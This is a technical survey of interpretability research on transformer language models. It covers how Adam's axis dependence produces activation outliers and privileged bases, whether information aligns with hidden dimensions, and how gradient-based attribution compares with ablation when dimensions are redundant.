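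Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign. If two weights have the gradient (3, 1) and the step size is η, Adam moves them by (−η, −η), while plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves by (−η, −η), but in the original axes this is (−1.41η, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

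Caples and Neuhaus, in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested the suspicion by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with both methods. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed at about the Gaussian value with gradient descent and momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

#### An optimiser that works in rotated axes

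Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried to keep Adam's speed without the outliers it produces. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of softmax so that an attention head can give little weight to every token and doesn't need an attention sink.

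In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes reduced kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 at the others. Perplexity was 13.4 before and 13.3 after. The largest activation at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 56,798 to 182. Rotating the vector could not by itself explain this drop, because spreading 56,798 evenly over 2,000 dimensions would still leave about 1,270 in each. The training changes must have also shrunk the activations along the extreme direction.

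Shorter runs with 130 million parameters separate the causes:

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One scale | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One scale | softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8× longer | One scale | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One scale | Ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
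| OrthoAdam | A scale per dimension | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| Adam | A scale per dimension | softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |

With a separate scale for each dimension, as in Llama, OrthoAdam produced even higher kurtosis than Adam, so Adam is not the only cause. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found, because either Adam or the separate scales may be enough to favour the axes even when the other is removed.

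Other work also shows that models can do without the outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that changing only the architecture, while keeping Adam and standard training recipes, made activations much smaller. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image models already trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They penalised the largest singular values of the weights, which limit how strongly a layer can amplify its input. This greatly reduced outliers inside the feedforward blocks while maintaining accuracy. Switching to Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour particular axes, helped little during fine-tuning, so the optimiser may matter most early in training.

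#### Different axes, different models

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's dependence on the axes affects what a model learns as well as its individual coordinate values. An attention head's scores depend on the matrices W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. Applying the same rotation to both matrices leaves this product unchanged, so a model and its rotated copy start as the same function. Gradient descent keeps their functions identical. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the difference between their products was 56% as large as the products themselves. This result concerns the axes inside an attention head rather than those of the hidden vector, but Adam's dependence on the axes is the cause in both cases.

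Singh also proves that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo are equivariant to rotations, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not. Adam is equivariant to reordering the axes and flipping their signs, so the number 401 can be arbitrary in BERT even if the axis it labels is not.

The standard axes also seem to help Adam learn. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that randomly rotating Adam's axes across all the weights slowed GPT-2's training by 16%. Rotating them only within each layer slowed it less. OrthoAdam, which rotates each weight matrix separately, reached about the same perplexity as Adam, perhaps because Kaul and colleagues trained long enough to make up for a small slowdown.

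### How much information lines up with the axes?

Large values along an axis don't mean that the axis represents anything. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026). They took a target, such as one dimension of another model's hidden vectors, and found the single axis whose values correlated best with it on some sentences. They then measured the correlation on new sentences, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the axes.

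The original axes did slightly better than rotated ones. When the targets came from other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. For human brain responses to the same sentences, it was 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. For linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the average gains ranged from 0.018 to 0.054. The advantage was consistent, since the original axes did better in all 12 models in the first two comparisons. A rotation optimised for the target did far better than the original axes, so most of the relevant information lies in directions that combine several dimensions.

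One of the tests by De Varda and colleagues comes close to measuring whether gradients are concentrated. They trained linear probes for the linguistic properties and examined how the weights were distributed. A linear probe's weights are its gradient with respect to its input. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the original axes than after random rotation. The original axes also matched other models better than rotated axes did. This advantage was close to zero before training and grew during it, so most of it is learned. De Varda and colleagues did not test the input embeddings, where Cheng and colleagues measured gradients.

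In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that models can organise their hidden vectors around almost any set of axes. Two GPT-2-size models trained from different seeds used nearly perpendicular sets of directions for the same intermediate content, even after Oskin aligned the directions they used for output. Oskin also chose a random set of axes before training and added a penalty for correlations between the coordinates in those axes. In the layers concerned, the models' hidden vectors became organised around the chosen axes, with no loss in benchmark scores.

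### Feedforward units have fixed axes

Inside a feedforward block, the nonlinear function fixes the axes. The block expands the hidden vector into a longer list of units, applies the nonlinear function to each unit separately, and then combines the units into the vector it adds. Rotating the units before the nonlinear function and rotating them back afterward changes the result. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues could rotate the units only after the nonlinear function, which required an extra operation each time the model runs.

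These fixed axes allow much smaller explanations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They scored every unit at every token by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. They kept the top-scoring units, set all the others to their mean values, and measured how much of that preference remained on new sentences.

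With integrated gradients, they needed about 100 times fewer feedforward units than coordinates of the feedforward blocks' outputs. A fixed matrix turns the units into the output, so the difference comes from the choice of axes used to describe the block's work, although the list of units is also longer (14,336 per layer, against 4,096 hidden dimensions).

They then switched to a faster method, RelP, which treats the normalisation and nonlinear functions as constants when computing gradients. About 200 units were now enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. The model has about 459,000 units per token. The units did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

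The 200 units are therefore both sufficient and necessary in the original model. But the test covers only the choice between singular and plural in template sentences, with 40 held-out pairs per template, and it leaves attention running normally. On another task, Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a single unit that could switch its top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

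So concentration in feedforward units is easier to interpret than concentration in hidden dimensions, because rotating the feedforward units' axes to remove it would change the function the network computes.

### Important coordinates or important directions?

A model might rely on a few coordinates, or on a few directions that each mix hundreds of coordinates. The table compares four simple patterns that the 768-dimensional gradients of many samples could follow. For each pattern, it gives the average share of the squared gradient in each sample's top 100 coordinates, and the share along the single direction that captures the most across all samples.

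| Pattern of gradients | Top 100, original axes | Top 100, after random rotation | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values in the same 10 coordinates | 100% | 51% | 10% |
| One fixed direction, along an axis | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| One fixed direction, not along an axis | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| A new random direction for each sample | 51% | 51% | 0.1% |

The third pattern is as simple as the second, because one number per sample describes it completely. But ranking the coordinates would show only the concentration expected by chance.

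Seeing the same dimensions recur across samples doesn't show that the coordinates are special either. If every sample's gradient lies along one fixed line, the same 100 dimensions rank highest for every sample, and this is still true after a random rotation, though with a different set of 100.

Gradients that lie in a random plane produce much the same effect. Suppose each sample has one gradient, and these gradients are spread evenly over all directions in the plane. Dimension i's gradient is then Rᵢ cos θ, where θ varies between samples and Rᵢ depends on how the plane lies relative to axis i. To make the top 100, an entry must be about 1.51 times the typical size. Since |cos θ| exceeds 0.71 half of the time, a dimension with Rᵢ above 2.14 makes the top 100 for more than half of the samples. A fraction e^(−2.14²/2), or 10%, of dimensions have an Rᵢ this large.

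That comes to about 78 dimensions, close to the 80 or so that Cheng and colleagues found. The most frequent dimension would recur in only about 73% of samples, so one direction in the plane would have to dominate to match the 89% for dimension 401. Recurrence alone therefore can't rule out a few important directions with no special coordinates, although the calculation doesn't show that their gradients lay in a plane.

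Some experiments look for important directions explicitly. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, score a direction u by

(uᵀCu) × (uᵀHu)

where the first factor is the average squared value along u and the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes along u. Like gradient times input, the score combines size with sensitivity. SliceGPT uses size alone. At a 30% pruning rate, Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity rose from 11.8 to 57.2 with SliceGPT and to 30.1 with the combined score, so the directions with the largest values are not always the most important.

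In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda scrambled a small set of high-variance directions partway through several models as they generated text. The text diverged from the original after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 for a random set of 12 directions. But high-variance directions hold larger values, so scrambling them also changed the hidden vector more.

#### Repeating the selection after a rotation

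To find out whether the coordinates themselves matter, researchers can repeat top-k selection in rotated axes:

1. Draw a random rotation Q and compute Qx and Qg for every vector x and gradient g.
2. Rank the rotated coordinates with the same score as before, and keep the top k.
3. Set the other coordinates to zero, multiply by Qᵀ to return to the original axes, and run the rest of the model.
4. Repeat with several rotations, and compare the accuracy with that of the top k original dimensions.

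If the original dimensions do clearly better, their axes are special. If both do equally well, the original result doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and either redundancy or a few important directions could explain it. A third run that keeps the leading principal components of the gradients would help distinguish between them. If very few components are enough, the model relies on a few directions.

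The comparison is fair only if the same rule replaces the discarded values for every choice of axes. Here too, replacing them with their means is safer than replacing them with zeros, because zeros could let large constant values bias the comparison toward the original axes.

Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on image models, without the ranking, and found that random neurons beat random directions. Cheng and colleagues did not report the rotation control for BERT's input embeddings. It would need no retraining, since the rotation can be applied and undone before the first layer.

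## Does a large gradient score show that the model relies on a dimension?

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a dimension, but a model relies on a dimension only if it would perform worse without that dimension. A dimension's gradient and the model's reliance on it can differ even in a classifier with only two dimensions, especially if one dimension duplicates the other.

### Four classifiers with two dimensions

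Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and x₁ is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. The other dimension, x₂, is a coin flip in one of the cases below and an exact copy of x₁ in the rest. The table describes a positive review where both dimensions are 1, so gradient times input equals the gradient. The three "drop" columns show how far the output f falls when x₁, x₂ or both are set to zero. The last column gives the accuracy of a new classifier trained on x₂ alone; one trained on x₁ alone would always be right.

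| Case | Gradient | Drop without x₁ | Drop without x₂ | Drop without both | New classifier on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused copy: f = x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Unused noise: f = x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Averaged copies: f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Either is enough: f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The original classifier f doesn't use x₂, so every test of f gives the same results whether x₂ is a copy or noise. Only the new classifier's results differ between the two cases. When attribution is concentrated in a few dimensions, the low-scoring dimensions may therefore be either redundant or irrelevant. The accuracy that Cheng and colleagues got from 100 to 300 dimensions is also compatible with either possibility for the remaining dimensions.

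Averaging redundant dimensions spreads the scores out. If f were the average of 768 dimensions that were exact copies of each other, each would get 1/768 of the total and the participation ratio would be 768, although any one of them would be enough to compute f. So evenly spread attribution doesn't show that a task needs many dimensions.

When either dimension alone is enough for the prediction, the scores miss the model's reliance on them. The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show that gradients and single ablations both fail when the output is saturated. Gradient times input is zero for every review here, because positive reviews have a zero gradient and negative reviews have a gradient of (1, 1) but inputs of zero.

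Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each dimension 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each value with a reference value and also gives each dimension 0.5. Both methods fix the saturated case, but their scores still don't distinguish an unused copy from noise.

### Why single removals miss redundancy

The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) acts as an OR gate, since its output is 1 if either input is 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built the same gate into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. It tested three methods for finding important components, and none of them identified both heads.

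One remedy is to restore components instead of removing them. If we start from (0, 0), where f is 0, and restore either dimension, the output rises to 1, so both get full credit. But restoring fails for an AND gate such as min(x₁, x₂), where restoring one input alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal-type interventions recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring-type interventions do the reverse. Researchers who suspect redundancy therefore need both types of intervention.

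The algebra shows what a ranking of single dimensions leaves out. Let g be the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives, and δ₁ and δ₂ the changes to the two dimensions. The change in the output is approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ½H₁₁δ₁² + ½H₂₂δ₂² + H₁₂δ₁δ₂

The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a smooth OR gate. At (1, 1), every term in the formula is zero except the last. Removing both dimensions makes δ₁ = δ₂ = −1, and H₁₂ is also −1, so the output changes by H₁₂δ₁δ₂ = −1. This change comes entirely from the interaction between the two dimensions, which testing one dimension at a time cannot measure. BERT's 768 dimensions form 294,528 pairs, and larger groups can also interact.

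### How well do gradients predict the effect of a removal?

Even without redundancy, a gradient only estimates the effect of removing a dimension. Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's value with its value on a different input. Attribution patching estimates the effect of this replacement by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two values.

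*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects for connections between model components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice the true effect.

Gradients can also miss important components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many components of Pythia-12B that had large true effects but ranked low by gradient. One cause was saturated attention, where softmax already gives a token nearly all or none of the weight, so small changes have little effect.

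Another cause was cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to make a shortlist, then checking it with real interventions.

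*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinearity in the network after the component. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term for each component, ½δᵀHδ, which takes one extra backward pass. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also use the ratio of the second-order term to the original estimate as a warning sign. The correction helps gradients predict the effect of removing one component, so it cannot reveal an OR gate, where removing one component alone has no effect. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their component rankings leave out the interaction terms.

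### Groups that matter more than their members

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient and ablation rankings of components in small transformers that had learned to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model had 20 components, 16 attention heads and four feedforward blocks. The models trained on lists of three to seven integers, and Ye tested them on longer ones. A component's gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. Its ablation score was the drop in accuracy when Ye replaced its output with its mean output.

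The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. The ten sorting models differed only in their random seed, yet their correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of the mean gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Ye then examined components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the single removals.

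That figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop, but a fair comparison would use the sum of the single drops. The paper is unclear about how many components each joint removal covered. The joint drop was about seven times the sum if each removal covered two components, and about four times the sum if it covered all the heads in this category, about 3.5 per model. The effect also varied between models. In one, removing a single component caused an average drop of 9 points and removing them together caused a drop of 14, so there was no sign that the components compensated for each other.

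The joint result suggests that the gradient scores were partly right. These components mattered as a group, although removing them one at a time didn't show this. When Ye removed the two most "overrated" components from each sorting model, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most "underrated" ones. In the reversal models, removing the underrated components lowered accuracy more, by 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the overrated ones. This is partly expected, because Ye used the damage from removing each component to decide which ones were underrated.

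The study applies to hidden dimensions only by analogy, because it scored whole heads and feedforward blocks in four-layer models and used gradients of weights rather than of hidden values. Part of the mismatch came from comparing different layers, since the average gradient was more than three times as large for heads in the second layer as for heads in the last. Ranking the 768 dimensions of one vector would avoid this problem but could still miss redundancy.

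### Ablation scores can mislead too

Ablation measures real changes in the output, but removing a very small component may change it too little to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed feedforward units from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and recorded the change in loss. The median effect of removing a single unit was 0.000024, well below the numerical error of about 0.0001. Mishra also ranked single units and groups of 100 units on two separate halves of the data. The correlation between the two halves' rankings was only 0.06 for single units, but 0.78 for the groups.

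Mishra also removed units in groups of 100 and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of its units' individual effects. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual units cancel out, but the sums may instead be mostly accumulated rounding error, since each individual effect was too small to measure. Anyone who ranks hidden dimensions by ablation should likewise check whether the ranking repeats on new data.

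Mishra's other finding shows how ablation can produce concentrated scores. Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, and the working usually contains the answer, so they predict the final answer with almost no error. When Mishra scored attention heads by how much removing each one raised the loss on the final answer, one head out of 336 accounted for 97% of the total. In a 7-billion-parameter model, one head out of 784 accounted for 99.6%.

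A component's share of the total effect can depend on whether effects are measured in logits or in loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the correct one leads by 8 logits. Removing one component reduces the lead by 8, and removing any one of ten others reduces it by 2. When the eleven effects are added up, the first component accounts for 29% of the total in logits. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), which rises by 0.69 when the lead falls to 0 but only by 0.002 when it falls to 6, so the first component accounts for 97% of the total in loss.

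The top head did matter, because it also ranked first when Mishra scored heads on the working instead of the final answer. But the final-answer ranking of the other heads was nearly useless. In the smaller model, removing the 40 heads ranked lowest by the final answer left accuracy on school maths problems 27.6 points lower than removing the 40 ranked lowest by the working.

### Removing dimensions in both orders

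A good way to test a ranking of dimensions is to remove them from lowest to highest, then restore them all and remove them in the opposite order. If the ranking is informative, the two orders should produce different curves. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*.

One study examined the output embeddings, the rows of the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. Each token has one row. The researchers measured each token's average probability over many texts, then used linear regression to predict the negative logarithm of that probability from the entries of the token's row. Each dimension's importance score was the size of its regression slope.

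They then set whole dimensions of the matrix to zero, without any retraining, and compared the model's generated text with the original model's using MAUVE, a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. When they started with the least important dimensions, they could remove 30 to 40% before MAUVE fell below 0.80. When they started with the most important ones, quality dropped sharply at once. In this test, the scores therefore identified dimensions that the model needs.

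However, Cho and colleagues don't describe a run that removes dimensions in random order. We know the top-ranked dimensions are special, but the lowest-ranked ones may be no more dispensable than a random selection. A model may also be seriously damaged despite a MAUVE of 0.80. Llama and Qwen almost completely lost the ability to solve maths problems when Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final hidden state.

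The scores may also reflect a dimension's average value rather than its full importance. According to the paper's derivation, the slope for a dimension is approximately minus the average value of the last hidden state in that dimension. A dimension with a large constant value therefore scores high, while one that varies strongly with the context but averages zero scores low. The large constant value resembles the constant push towards common words that Macocco and colleagues found in outlier dimensions. Setting the ablated dimensions to their means would show how much of the sharp drop comes from losing this constant.

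Researchers who remove dimensions in both orders still can't tell whether the low-ranked ones hold an unused copy of the information or only noise. To find out, they would also need to train a new output layer on the low-ranked dimensions alone.

### Learning which components to keep

Another approach is to search directly for components that are enough to preserve the output. *Matryoshka attribution*, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gives every component a trainable score and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

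1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn each score sᵢ into a mask value between 0 and 1, αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and c is a constant chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Replace each component's value with αᵢ times its own value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on a contrasting input.
4. Run the model, measure how well it keeps its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

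Because k varies, the result is a single ranking that should work for subsets of any size.

The mask's gradients are computed on a network with many components already weakened, so the method can detect some redundancy that an ordinary gradient, computed on the intact network, misses. For example, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) doesn't depend on a third dimension, x₃, but at (1, 1, 1) the ordinary gradient is zero for all three dimensions. With zero as the contrasting value and a budget of 1, all three masks start at 1/3 and the output is 2/3. Increasing the mask on x₁ or x₂ then raises the output, but increasing the mask on x₃ has no effect, so training moves x₁ and x₂ up the ranking.

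Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores equal integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a weighting along the path. Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come from later steps, when the masks already reflect what the method has learned.

The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, measures how far the right answer leads the alternative, and divides this lead by the full model's lead. The score is the average of this ratio over subset sizes. Subsets that copied the full model perfectly at every size would score about 1.

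The subsets' lead was on average more than five times the full model's, probably because the method learned to remove components that favour the wrong answer. A score of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the subsets imitate the model closely. The benchmark also gives most of its weight to large subsets.

Arora and colleagues point out both problems and add a measure called compactness, which is how often the subset still scores the right answer higher, with more weight on small subsets. By this measure, their method was the best or slightly behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component. It could beat integrated gradients if they drew small budgets more often, but with a somewhat lower benchmark score.

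These tests scored heads, feedforward units and connections, not hidden dimensions. The procedure could also be useful for BERT's input embeddings, but it would rank an unused copy no higher than noise, because the frozen model uses neither.

### Information that a model encodes but does not use

The unused copy in the table is information that the representation encodes but the model doesn't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argued that researchers who rank dimensions with probes often confuse encoded information with information the model uses. They studied the 768 dimensions in each of three layers of multilingual BERT, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages.

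They introduced a way to rank dimensions and compared it with two others. Their method trains no probe and ranks dimensions by how much each one's mean value differs between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words. Of the other two, one uses the weights of a linear probe, and the other is the Gaussian method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.

Their first criticism concerns how researchers evaluate rankings. The usual test trains a probe on the top k dimensions, so accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other type did with its own best ranking. High accuracy from a few selected dimensions may therefore reflect the probe more than the selection.

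To find out which dimensions the model uses, the researchers changed the top-ranked ones and let the remaining layers predict the word. Zeroing about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the two later layers, usually had no effect on the output. The order of removal hardly mattered, and in some cases removing dimensions from the bottom of a ranking worked better than removing them from the top. This suggests that many dimensions are redundant, but the task was also easy because the researchers did not hide any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had already seen.

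Shifting the dimensions worked much better than zeroing them. To change the gender of a Spanish word, for example, the researchers moved its top-ranked dimensions from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. Shifting 50 dimensions in layer 2 made the model predict the same word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

The Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy for small sets of dimensions but did worst in these interventions. For English tense in layer 2, shifting 150 dimensions from the Gaussian ranking changed the tense of 26% of words, while shifting 30 from the ranking by mean difference changed 38%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

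However, the comparison favours the paper's own ranking, which is based on the difference between the means. Each shift is proportional to that difference, so the top-ranked dimensions are automatically the ones that move furthest. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference between the means for the top dimension. The results show that these dimensions can change the prediction, but the model may depend on them less for ordinary inputs.

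The distinction affects how to read the earlier selection experiments. Dalvi et al. and Grósz et al. trained new classifiers on the selected dimensions, so they measured what information those dimensions encode. Fukuhata and Kano kept the original output layer of fine-tuned BERT, so their two or three dimensions were enough for the model's own classifier.

### The missing comparison for hidden dimensions

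No published study seems to rank a language model's hidden dimensions by both gradient and ablation and compare the rankings. Some studies come close. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measured importance by erasing single dimensions of word vectors and hidden layers in older networks, not by gradient. Two dimensions of the GloVe word vectors stood out, and their values correlated with word frequency. Training with dropout spread importance more evenly across dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* also ablated single dimensions, but compared the results with cosine similarity.

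Studies of feedforward units and other neurons have tested gradient scores, with mixed results. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that in three models with 70 billion parameters, ranking neurons by gradient size failed to find the ones whose removal crippled the model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, gradients multiplied by activations worked better than gradients alone. Arora and colleagues used a modified gradient to pick feedforward units for verb agreement, and those units proved both sufficient and necessary. Gradient scores can therefore identify components that a model relies on, but interventions were needed to confirm that reliance.

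Researchers could make the same comparison for BERT's input embeddings. Replacing each dimension in turn with its mean across all tokens of a sentence takes 768 runs per sentence, or 384,000 runs for 500 sentences, which is practical for a model of this size. Researchers could compare the resulting ranking with the gradient ranking, then remove increasingly large groups of dimensions from the top, from the bottom and at random.
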